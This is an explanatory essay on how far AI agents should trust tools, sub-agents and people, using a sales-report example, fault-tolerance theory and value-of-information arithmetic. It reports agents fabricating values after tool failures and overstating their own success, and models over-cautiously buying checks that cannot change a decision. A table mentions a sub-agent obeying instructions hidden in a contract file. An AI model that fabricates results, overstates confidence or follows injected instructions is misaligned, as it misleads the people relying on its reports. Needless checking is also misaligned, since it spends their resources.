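# How far an AI agent should assume that people, tools and other agents will behave as expected

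## What an agent takes for granted, and what planning costs

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps. Most current agents run on a large language model, which decides at each step whether to query a database, run some code, hand part of the job to another agent or ask a person for a decision. Few of these steps depend on the agent alone, since the database has to return the right rows and the person has to reply. A *counterpart* is any person, tool or other AI agent whose behaviour affects whether the agent's plan works. Every plan assumes that each counterpart will behave in a certain way, and this is the counterpart's *expected behaviour*, which the planning literature calls "nominal". A *deviation* is any departure from it, whether caused by error, self-interest or hostility.

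The question of how much good behaviour to assume is older than language models. Designers of fault-tolerant computers faced it around 1980, when they had to decide how badly a broken machine might behave. Economists had already approached it by asking how much calculation a real decision-maker can do. Both lines of work matter for AI agents. An agent that assumes good behaviour can make a short plan with little computation, but the plan fails when a counterpart does. Assuming the worst requires more computation and checks, adds delay, and sometimes loses cooperation that was available.

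### A sales report with three counterparts

Suppose an agent must report a company's sales for the last quarter. It has a database tool that holds the invoices and a sub-agent, a second AI agent that follows its instructions, which reads the customer contracts and summarises the rebates the company owes. A manager approves the report before it goes to the board. In this invented example, there are 1,200 invoices worth €12 million and 40 contracts with rebates totalling €500,000, so the correct sales figure is €11.5 million. Correcting a wrong figure costs the company €10,000.

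The simplest plan is to query the database, ask the sub-agent for the rebates, subtract, and send the result to the manager. It takes a good deal for granted:

- The database is running, applies the date filter as written, returns every matching invoice and holds up-to-date records.
- The sub-agent opens all 40 contracts, finds the rebates in them, invents none, and takes instructions from nobody but the agent.
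- The manager answers before the deadline, reads the report, would notice a figure out of line with earlier quarters, and wants the figure to be right.

Early planning programs deliberately made assumptions of this kind. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) listed three "perfect knowledge assumptions" behind them: the planner knows the starting conditions in full, every action has a predictable outcome, and nothing in the world changes except through the planner's own actions. The third is false whenever there is a counterpart, whose actions also change the world. Pryor and Collins still wrote that relying on the assumptions can be worthwhile if the uncertainty is small or recovering from a failure takes little effort. Their example of a failure that is hard to recover from is leaving an umbrella at home because the forecast is sunny. Once it rains, the umbrella can't be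 used. Similarly, the sales agent can recover from missing invoices by running the query again if it discovers them before the report goes out, but not after the board has acted on the figure.

One of the two ways to get this wrong is *over-reliance*, which means depending on a counterpart more than the evidence and the stakes justify. Suppose the database returns at most 1,000 rows per query and gives no notice that it has cut the rest. The agent receives invoices totalling €10 million, at an average of €10,000 each, subtracts the rebates and reports €9.5 million, which is €2 million too low. For a few cents, a second query asking only for the number of matching invoices would have returned 1,200 and shown that 200 were missing. An agent that skips such a cheap *check* (an action that, at some cost, tests a counterpart's output or reliability before the agent acts on it) relies on the database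 too much.

*Over-caution* means paying for checks, backups or delay that cost more than the losses they prevent. Suppose the agent has two more sub-agents re-read the 40 contracts, hires a paralegal to compare the three summaries and waits for a second manager, for €1,500 in all. If the first summary had a 2 per cent chance of spoiling the report, at a loss of €10,000, the expected loss was €200, and no precaution against it could be worth more than that. If a wrong figure would have cost €1 million, the expected loss would have been €20,000 and the €1,500 might have been well spent. Telling over-caution from prudence therefore requires knowing the stakes and the counterpart's record, as well as the agent's behaviour. Decision theory gives an exact rule for when a check is worth its cost.

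Most of the evidence suggests that current agents trust tools too much. When Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted web search results in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the 14 models they evaluated adopted the false result 68 per cent of the time on average.

### Why thinking has a price

An agent could in principle avoid over-reliance by planning for every deviation in advance. If each of the twelve assumptions listed above can hold or fail, there are 4,096 combinations, and more if we count the different ways a database can be wrong. *Planning cost* is the computation, time and money spent working out a plan, not carrying it out, and it grows quickly with the number of things the plan allows for. Cassandra, a planning program that Pryor and Collins built, prepared a branch for every known outcome of every known source of uncertainty that affected its goals. It had no way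 of judging whether an outcome was worth planning for, and Pryor and Collins reported that it was too slow for practical use.

The economist Herbert Simon had made the general point four decades earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which set out three textbook rules for choosing rationally. All three apply to the sales report. Under the certainty rule, the chooser assumes each action has one known outcome and picks the best, as the agent does when it treats the database's total as correct. Under the probabilistic rule, the chooser weighs each possible outcome by its probability, so the agent would allow for some chance of missing rows. Under the max-min rule, the chooser assumes each action will have its worst possible outcome and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the idea behind *worst-case planning*.

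Simon objected that every one of these rules demands too much. The chooser must put a value on each possible outcome and rank them all consistently, and the rules leave no room for unforeseen consequences. He found "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He suggested that people instead simplify their picture of the situation until it fits their computing capacity, then look for something good enough. A person selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes an offer that beats it. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions. There were roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations sixteen moves ahead, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked only for lines that led to a clearly won position.

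Work in this tradition is called *bounded rationality*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, the term now covers models of effective behaviour that weaken or reject the idealised conditions of perfect rationality. On this view, assuming that the database returns every row is a simplification in Simon's sense, and it prunes a large part of the tree. Simon's account explains why an agent must simplify, but it gives a designer little help in choosing which simplifications to make.

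One natural reply is to count deliberation costs as part of the decision. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971, defining a second type of rationality as maximising expected utility with those costs included. But an agent that looks for the ideal amount of deliberation has to deliberate about that too, and Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, pointed out that this second problem is often harder than the first. They also saw little value in a standard that ignores time altogether, because a chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

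Their solution follows Russell and Wefald's *Do the Right Thing* (1991), which treated rationality as a property of programs running on finite machines over time, rather than of single decisions. Let V(l, M, E) be the value of the results when program l runs on machine M in environment E. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among all the programs M can run. The definition needs no separate allowance for deliberation, because a program's slowness already lowers the value of its results. It also avoids the regress, because the designer does the optimising by choosing among programs, and the program only has to run.

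For the sales agent this changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose the database loses rows in one report out of a thousand, and the only available check is a reconciliation by hand at €50. A program that never reconciles will lose €10,000 over a thousand reports; one that always does will spend €50,000. The first program is better, and it remains better on the day it sends the board a wrong figure. A single failure is weak evidence that the designer assumed too much. (It is also true that designers almost never know V, so bounded optimality is more useful as a way of framing the question than as a recipe.)

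*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of planning with a language model into three parts: the tokens (chunks of text) the model must generate, the time this takes, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. The planning advantage is the expected gain in future reward from adopting a new plan instead of keeping the old one, and an agent should plan when this advantage exceeds the cost. Paglieri and colleagues ran a Llama 3.3 model, well behind today's best, through two game-like environments: a maze of connected nodes that it could see only locally, and a simplified relative of Minecraft. They varied how often the model wrote a plan across runs: at every step, every second step, every fourth, and so on, or never.

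Planning at an intermediate frequency gave the best results in both environments. Planning at every step predictably used more tokens, but it also gave worse results than planning less often, which Paglieri and colleagues attribute to backtracking and wavering between subgoals. The experiment suggests that extra deliberation can harm performance as well as waste money, but it doesn't settle how much suspicion is worthwhile, because neither environment contained another party that might mislead the agent.

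### How counterparts deviate

No agent can plan separately for every deviation from expected behavior, so designers group deviations. The groups can be roughly ordered from mild to severe by how much freedom to do damage the designer assumes the counterpart has.

| Deviation | In the sales report | What reaches the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | The database goes down | An error, or nothing |
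| Omitting | The sub-agent skips six contracts | A reply with parts missing |
| Returning wrong data silently | The database ignores the date filter and adds in last year's invoices | A well-formed wrong total |
| Pursuing its own interest | The manager's bonus depends on sales, so she waves through a figure that is too high | A plausible approval |
| Acting to harm | An outsider hides instructions in a contract file, and the sub-agent follows them | Whatever suits the outsider |

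The order is a weak guide to the damage in any one case, and a week without a database may well do more harm than a manager's small self-serving error. The classes also overlap. An omission with no visible gap, like the 1,000 rows returned as though they were the whole table, is a *silent failure*, meaning a deviation that gives no error signal.

Silent failures are easy to provoke in real services. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent deliberately flawed requests to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service. When a request used a plausible but wrong filter name, 10 of the 15 ignored the filter for at least one such name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. In the worst case, the count was 691 times too large. Six of the 14 APIs that could be tested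 for page size returned fewer records per page than requested, again without an error, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. These figures measure how services respond to bad requests, not how often agents send them.

A reply of this kind contains nothing suspicious, so reading it more carefully won't help. Dip and colleagues tested it with extra queries. The number of invoices dated last quarter plus the number not dated last quarter must equal the total. If the sales database holds 5,000 invoices and 1,200 are from last quarter, the two counts should be 1,200 and 3,800. A database that ignores the date filter returns 5,000 both times, for a sum of 10,000. The test takes two additional calls for each filter, and it would miss out-of-date records, because their counts still add up.

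What an agent does after a failure depends heavily on whether it gets a signal that something went wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. Under every prompt, the biggest influence on this rate was whether the tool's response declared the failure, and agents that were told of it reported it honestly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents accepted faulty data on first contact, before any retry, and that between 6 and 26 per cent of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. This is a good reason to rank stopping as the mildest deviation, since the agent at least knows that it has a problem.

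An error signal can also mislead. The sales agent submits its report for approval, the connection times out, and the agent submits the report again, although the first submission went through, so the manager receives two copies. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a remedy for this case, in which an action takes effect but the agent receives an error or an incomplete response. The remedy is a small piece of code around the tool that checks for the intended result before allowing a retry.

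### What pessimism costs among machines

Distributed computing, the study of systems made of many communicating machines, gives the clearest measure of what pessimistic assumptions require, because researchers can calculate how many machines a system needs under each assumption. The standard problem is agreement, in which several machines must settle on one value even though some of them are faulty. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) considers four "increasingly destructive" kinds of fault. A machine may stop for good, lose messages it sends or receives, behave arbitrarily in a system where machines sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, or behave arbitrarily in a system without signatures. Computer scientists call arbitrary faults *Byzantine*, a term that covers both malice and bizarre malfunction.

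If messages can be late by an unknown amount, as they can on most real networks, a system needs at least 2f + 1 machines in total to tolerate f machines that crash or lose messages, and at least 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine ones. Tolerating one faulty machine therefore takes three machines if the fault is a crash or lost messages and four if it is Byzantine. Tolerating three takes seven and ten, respectively.

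When up to f of n machines may be faulty, a machine has to act after n − f replies, because the other f may never arrive. Two groups of n − f machines could then back different values. Any two such groups share at least n − 2f members. If faulty machines can only stop responding, one shared member is enough to prevent the conflict, because it won't back both values, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If faulty machines can send false messages, every shared member might be faulty and back both values. The groups must then share more than f members, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

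The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which uses a story about generals around a besieged city to show why three participants cannot cope with one traitor. A commander sends orders to two lieutenants, who tell each other what they received. The first lieutenant receives "attack", but the second tells him the order was "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. If the commander is loyal, the first lieutenant must attack. Since he cannot tell the cases apart, he has to attack in both. By the same argument, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats. With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can take a majority vote.

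Adding machines also adds messages. In Lamport and colleagues' procedure, each lieutenant relays what he heard to all the others, and guarding against more traitors requires further rounds of relaying. Four generals guarding against one traitor exchange 9 messages for a single order, while seven guarding against two exchange 156.

With unforgeable signatures, a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order, and Lamport and colleagues proved that the loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are. Their proof assumes that every message sent arrives and that a general can tell when one was not sent. Dwork and colleagues showed that when message delays are uncertain, signatures no longer reduce the number of generals needed, which returns to 3f + 1 for f traitors. The number needed to tolerate traitors therefore depends on what else the designer assumes, in this case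 about the network.

These numbers apply to groups with no trusted centre. The sales agent has an easier task because it makes the decision alone. If bad databases always stop visibly, the agent needs f + 1 copies to tolerate f failures, and it can use any one that answers. If bad databases return wrong totals, it needs 2f + 1 copies so that the right answers outvote the wrong ones. Tolerating one failure therefore takes two databases in the first case and three in the second. Both figures assume that the copies fail independently. Three copies of the same software with the same faulty date filter will all return the same wrong total, so voting won't catch the error.

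### Self-interest as a class of its own

Byzantine methods need a limit on the number of faulty participants. Assuming one is reasonable when faults come from broken hardware or the occasional intruder, but not when every participant gains by breaking the rules. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) makes this point about systems whose machines belong to different owners. Its example is a backup service in which members store one another's files. Each member would like to have its own files stored without giving disk space in return. If selfishness counts as a fault, all the members may be faulty at once, and adding machines will not help.

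The BAR model therefore has three classes of participant. *Byzantine* participants may depart from the protocol in any way and for any reason. *Altruistic* ones follow it exactly, even when departing from it would benefit them. *Rational* ones depart from it if and only if doing so increases their net benefit, measured by a known utility function. The designer then writes the protocol so that following it is in a rational participant's interest. Only the Byzantine participants count towards f, and the guarantees hold even if no participant is altruistic.

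Much of the design removes small incentives to deviate from the protocol. A machine that owes a message gets no service from the others until it sends it. The message that reports a timeout is as long as the longest possible command, so a false report saves no bandwidth. Machines that respond at the wrong time have to do extra work. The protocol also needs 3f + 2 machines, where the ordinary Byzantine one needs 3f + 1. A member whose proposal has stalled benefits if that proposal wins, while the others benefit from ending the round, and the extra machine lets the protocol exclude the proposer from the closing steps. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to 10 machines in under four minutes and guaranteed recovery if three of them failed.

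For the manager with the sales bonus, the model adds an option between trusting her and replacing her. If the agent assumes she is altruistic, an inflated figure goes through. If it assumes she is Byzantine, it can't rely on her approval, and the company needs another approver. If it assumes she is rational, the company can leave her in place and change what she gains, for instance by taking back the bonus when an audit finds an error.

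The middle course has conditions. Aiyer and colleagues relied on a trusted authority to control who joined the service, and assumed that members benefited from it in the long run. They classed as Byzantine both members who colluded and any participant "optimizing for an unknown utility function". A sub-agent's aims are harder to establish than those of a manager whose bonus scheme the company can read. While nobody can say what the sub-agent is optimising for, their model does not justify treating it as rational.

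## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

An agent that can't tell what a sub-agent is optimising for can still check its work before using it. Checking takes time and money, though, and the work is usually fine. Suppose the sub-agent that summarises the company's rebates produces a wrong summary with probability p. If the agent uses a wrong summary, the company loses L. The agent can pay a paralegal c to compare the summary with the contracts. This check detects a wrong summary with probability d, and the agent then pays r for a correct replacement. Assume for now that the paralegal never objects to a correct summary.

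### The break-even failure rate

Without the check, the expected cost is p·L. With it, the agent always pays c. It also pays r when the check finds an error, which happens with probability p·d, and it still loses L when the check misses one, with probability p·(1 − d). The check is worth buying if

c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L < p·L

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides leaves c + p·d·r < p·d·L, which rearranges to

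p·d·(L − r) > c

A check is worthwhile when p·d·(L − r), the chance of catching an error multiplied by what the catch saves, is greater than c. Dividing both sides by d·(L − r) shows that p must be above c / (d·(L − r)).

In the sales report, a wrong figure costs €10,000, so L = 100 in hundreds of euros. Suppose a replacement summary costs €1,000 (r = 10), the paralegal costs €200 (c = 2), and she spots four errors in five (d = 0.8). The threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 90), or about 2.8 per cent.

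| Chance the summary is wrong | Expected cost, no check | Expected cost, with check | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 5.00 | 2 + 0.40 + 1.00 = 3.40 | Check |
| 2 per cent | 2.00 | 2 + 0.16 + 0.40 = 2.56 | Skip |

The threshold falls as the cost of an error rises. If a wrong figure cost €1 million, the same check would be worth running at any failure rate above 1 in 4,000.

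Factories have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. Baudin (2017) describes the criterion that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one, then inspects every piece if the defect rate is above the result and none otherwise. For the sales report, the result is 2 per cent. The fuller rule gives 2.8 per cent because it accounts for the errors the paralegal misses and the cost of the replacement.

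The value of c has to cover everything the check uses up, including time. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that adding a verification stage to agents that use tools raised their token use to between 2.0 and 2.8 times its former level. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) built a survival game for teams of language models, in which a team lost a random member in every round where nobody committed to an answer. Only one model never learned to check a reliable teammate less. It did worst in every scenario where the teammate sometimes failed, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

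An agent often has several checks to choose from. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) uses a purely mathematical model to show that a more expensive check is worth buying over a cheaper one if the extra errors it catches are worth at least the extra price. Suppose each wrong summary that goes uncaught costs 90. A paralegal charges 2 per summary and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones, while a lawyer charges 5 and catches 95 per cent. If 10 per cent of summaries are wrong, hiring the lawyer beats not checking by 3.55 per summary, but hiring the paralegal beats it by 5.20. Paying the lawyer's extra 3 to catch another 15 per cent of the wrong summaries is worthwhile only when more than 22 per cent of all summaries are wrong.

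Their model also shows that p can be higher than a counterpart's own error rate, because each agent in a chain may inherit a mistake from the one before. If every step introduces an error 2 per cent of the time and nobody checks, 18 per cent of results are wrong after ten steps, and the share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. If each step catches 80 per cent of inherited errors, the share levels off at about 2.5 per cent. For the sales agent, a check is not worthwhile after one hand-off with a 2 per cent error rate, but it is after two, when the chance of an error is almost 4 per cent.

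### When the check raises false alarms

Real checks also object to good work. Let f be the chance that the paralegal flags a correct summary, and suppose the agent then pays r for a replacement it didn't need. The check now has to cover that expense as well:

p·d·(L − r) > c + (1 − p)·f·r

With f at 10 per cent, the threshold in the example rises from 2.8 to 4.1 per cent.

That is a realistic value for f. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before they run. Over 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. With those two rates in the sales example, and the price set to zero, the check still loses money if fewer than about 1.1 per cent of summaries are wrong, because replacing good summaries costs more than letting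 the rare bad one through. Two parts of Althoubi's program, which checked the syntax and whether the named tool existed, caught half of all errors with no false alarms, so an agent can reasonably run checks like those on nearly everything. All the false alarms came from the part that checked a command's options against the tool's help text.

*HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluated tools for verifying citations, similarly found that checks by language models were worth using only where many citations were wrong or a person reviewed the flagged ones, because the checks raised false alarms. They also cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools.

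A false alarm can also do more harm than a wasted repair. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, had a small language model check its own answers and change those that failed. On a set of common-sense questions, checking every answer cut accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 per cent, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In such a case, the loss from a false alarm is closer to L than to r in the formula.

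### Checks that cannot change the decision

It may seem odd that a free check can lose money, since the agent could simply ignore the result. In the example above, that is exactly what it should do. Suppose 1 per cent of summaries are wrong and the check has Althoubi's error rates. By Bayes' rule, a flagged summary is wrong with probability

0.01 × 0.958 / (0.01 × 0.958 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 8.8 per cent

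Using a flagged summary has an expected cost of 8.8, and replacing it costs 10. The agent should use the summary whether or not the check flags it, so the check is worth nothing.

Decision theorists measure this by the *value of information*, the expected improvement in outcome from learning something before deciding. It equals the expected cost of the best action now minus the average expected cost of the best action after each possible result. If the same action is best after every result, the value is zero. At a 5 per cent failure rate, a paralegal's check that raises no false alarms has a value of 3.60, which exceeds its price of 2.

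A check has value only because the agent can do something else if the check finds a problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a check scored by how far it lowers the expected loss of the action already planned can never get a positive score. Suppose that action has a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 5. A perfect check raises the expected loss to 100 one time in twenty and lowers it to 0 the other nineteen times, so the average is still 5.

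For the same reason, a counterpart can be too unreliable to be worth checking. If more than about 29 per cent of summaries are wrong, the agent does better to pay 10 for a replacement immediately than to pay 2 to check whether it needs one. Doctors face the same kind of choice when deciding whether to test a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

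As the stakes rise, an agent can move through similar stages even with the same counterpart. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. It can post printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They also show that, if the check is imperfect and the possible loss is large enough, the agent should decline without checking. Suppose an address is wrong 5 per cent of the time, declining to ship costs 10, and a check costs 2 and gives the right answer nine times in ten. By their formulas, the agent should ship unchecked if a mistake would cost less than about 76 and check first if it would cost between 76 and 1,320. Above 1,320 it should decline, since an address that passes the check still has a 0.6 per cent chance of being wrong.

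Wang and colleagues built a gate that chooses checks in this way and tested it on 640 simulated cases. The gate spent 34 per cent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. The gate sometimes looks two checks ahead, because two checks together can change the decision even when neither would alone.

Asking a person a question is also a check. *Value of Information* (2026) decides when an agent should question its user by using the value of information, a concept it traces to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures how well agents make this decision. In each test, a person knows facts that aren't in the records, and a solver calculates how much worse the agent's plan could be without each fact. Some facts are decoys that don't change the best plan, and a good agent doesn't ask about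 them. Questions also take up people's time, which can run short, as it did when confirmation requests from Waymo's driverless cars formed a backlog.

### When delegating also tests the counterpart

If the agent will deal with the same counterpart again, letting it do the work also shows how reliable it is, so a small job can test the counterpart before the agent trusts it with a larger one.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, calculate what this is worth with a standard recursion. Let h be everything the agent has seen so far and a an action open to it at stage t. The expected *cost-to-go* of a, meaning its cost from now to the end, is

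Q_t(h, a) = E[cost now | h, a] + Σ_o P(o | h, a) · V_{t+1}(h, a, o)

where o is the feedback that the action might produce and V is the cost-to-go of the best action available at the next stage. After the last stage V is zero. One therefore solves the last decision first, for every possible history, and works backwards.

In one scenario, an agent must do three jobs in order: a small one of type X, one of type Y and a large one of type X. For each job, it can delegate to a partner for free and see whether the partner succeeds, or pay for a backup that always works but learn nothing about the partner. For the three jobs in order, failure costs 4, 8 and 12, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. For each type of job, the partner has a 0.7 probability of being good, in which case it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. After the first job, a software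 update may change how good the partner is at X.

If the partner succeeded at the first job, it will succeed at the third and last with probability 0.735, even allowing for the update. Delegating the last job then has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, less than the backup's 3.5. If the partner failed at the first job, delegating the last would cost 5.88, so the agent should use the backup. If the agent used a backup for the first job, it has no evidence about X, and delegating the last job would cost 3.94, so it should again use the backup. Delegating the first job therefore costs 6.63 over all three jobs, while using the backup for it costs 7.54. Delegating saves 0.91, of which 0.68 comes from the first job itself and 0.23 from the information the agent gains.

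That 0.23 can settle the choice. If the first backup cost only 1.0, it would be cheaper for that job than delegating, at 1.12. The agent should still delegate, because the three-job total would be 6.63 against 6.74. (The Y job makes no difference to any of this. The partner's abilities at X and Y are independent, so a failure at Y is no reason to avoid it for X.)

### How well language models choose their checks

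Chu and Huang wrote 324 such scenarios, each with three decisions in a row. The scenarios cover 23 kinds of cooperation, including conflicting advice, shared scheduling and the choice of a contract. Because the prompt gives the partner's probabilities, the fees and the losses, they could calculate the exact optimal policy by working through every branch. A decision counts as correct if no other action has a lower expected cost.

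Seven models each went through every scenario once. The last two columns below cover the 74 scenarios in which the model could begin by testing one of two contributors. Testing was worth its fee in 42 of these and not in the other 32.

| Model | Decisions correct | All three correct | Unneeded tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
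| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |

Most of the testing errors were over-cautious. The seven models bought unneeded tests in 108 of 224 opportunities and skipped useful ones in 21 of 294. Of the 108 unneeded tests, 61 had no value even before the fee, because no result could have improved a later decision. Others gave information that had some value but was worth less than the fee. In one scenario, an archive team could test a junior contributor for a fee of 0.30, which would reduce the team's later losses by 0.046. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test, raising the expected total loss, fee included, from 10.009 to 10.262.

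This seems to contradict the finding that agents readily adopt corrupted tool results. I suspect the difference lies in the prompts.

Chu and Huang tell the model that its partner can fail and list the test among the model's options, but a model gets no warning that a search result is corrupted.

The models were better at changing their choice when they should than at changing it by the right amount. Chu and Huang compared their decisions in 36 pairs of prompts that differed only in the partner's record or the rules behind it. In all 36 pairs, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their choice when they should have, and only then. In one pair, though, both models bought too expensive a contract each time. After a success, the best response was to keep the ordinary contract, but they bought a more expensive one that rewards performance. After a failure, the performance contract was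 the best response, but they bought a guaranteed contract, which costs even more.

The models also differed in whether they would learn through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more at once but produced feedback that lowered the total cost. In one, following one adviser cost 1.860 at first, against 1.837 for reserving the routes that two advisers recommended. But reserving both routes showed only whether at least one had worked, and over three rounds it cost 9.282, against 8.681 for following one adviser. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the informative action in all 15 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Sonnet did buy similar information when it was labelled as a check. Seven of the 15 scenarios had a counterpart that offered a paid audit, and Sonnet bought the audit in all seven.

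Doing the probability calculations for the models had mixed results. For 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang added the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, given everything the model had seen. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that had been right, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five wrong that had been right. Qwen3.8 went from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but six of its eight corrected decisions involved an invalid response in one of the two runs.

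Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) found a much larger effect in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. Their model had to find a prize in one of three boxes, and each box it opened to check shrank the prize. The best policy is to guess once one box is likely enough to hold the prize, given how much another check would shrink it. A small model, Qwen3-8B, followed that policy in 94 per cent of cases when the prompt gave the probabilities and in 23 per cent when it didn't. The two results are compatible because Ding and colleagues supplied information that the model had no other way to get, while Chu and Huang's models could already derive the probabilities from the rules.

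### Where the probabilities come from

The main limit of Chu and Huang's benchmark is that the prompt supplies the probabilities and costs, which an agent at work has to estimate. Near-perfect scores show that a model can apply the rule, but they are little evidence that it would estimate those numbers accurately.

If the counterpart is a language model, asking it is a poor way to estimate p. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them, and every model was overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished its tasks estimated its success rate at 77 per cent, but the actual rate was 22 per cent. *Blind Spots* (2026) found gaps of 13 to 41 percentage points on command-line tasks, with the largest gaps among the smaller models. Suppose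 the rebate sub-agent reports that it is 98 per cent sure. Taken at face value, this means p is 2 per cent and the sales agent should skip the check. But if summaries reported with that confidence are right only 85 per cent of the time, p is 15 per cent, and skipping the check gives up an expected 8.8 per report, or €880.

Past results can correct such estimates. Ding and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy on a set of questions, fitted a curve from one to the other, and applied the curve to new questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.029. This method requires past cases where somebody knows the right answers, and there are often few of them. If three summaries in a hundred were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, a range that extends well below and well above the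 sales agent's threshold. An agent that counts only the errors it noticed will set p too low, because it misses silent failures.

The detection rate d is also uncertain, particularly if the check relies on the same tool as the work. Anand and Singh model a cheap test that becomes unreliable when a shared tool degrades. Such a fault both raises p and lowers d. If the paralegal's detection rate halved because she was reading the same corrupted files as the sub-agent, the threshold for using her would double to 5.6 per cent. In some cases in their model, when the tool is badly degraded, it is best to run no check, because the cheap one no longer works and the robust one costs more than it saves.

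### When deciding costs more than checking

Deciding whether to run a check can cost more than the check itself. If a second database query costs a few cents, an agent that uses a thousand tokens to estimate p, d and L has already spent more than that. Working out the value of a check is itself a computation, and *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. Applying this definition in full leads back to the regress that Russell and Subramanian described.

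The problem gets much harder when there are several possible checks. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites, which might hold gold worth 5, silver worth 3 and copper worth 2, or stay put for 1. It has five hours to run tests. The silver test takes three hours, and the others take two each. The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver and finding it wouldn't change where the robot digs. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold. The value of each test depends on the results of the others, and the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of tests. The paper proves that choosing the best first test is NP-hard (nobody knows a method that stays fast as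 such problems grow), even when each test is extremely simple.

The usual reply is that the agent doesn't have to do the calculation each time. A designer can work out the 2.8 per cent threshold once, and the agent then only has to compare the failure rate with it. A rough threshold also does little harm, because the hardest cases to decide are mostly those close to the threshold, where a wrong choice loses little. In the example, a wrong choice at a failure rate of p loses 72 times the distance between p and the threshold, so an agent that skips the check at 3 per cent loses an expected 0.16. When L is very large, even a close case can lose a lot, but then the simplest policy is to check every time.

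*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) similarly argues that deliberating perfectly about what to compute will often do worse than not deliberating at all, because it takes so much computation, but that a modest amount of deliberation can do better than either.

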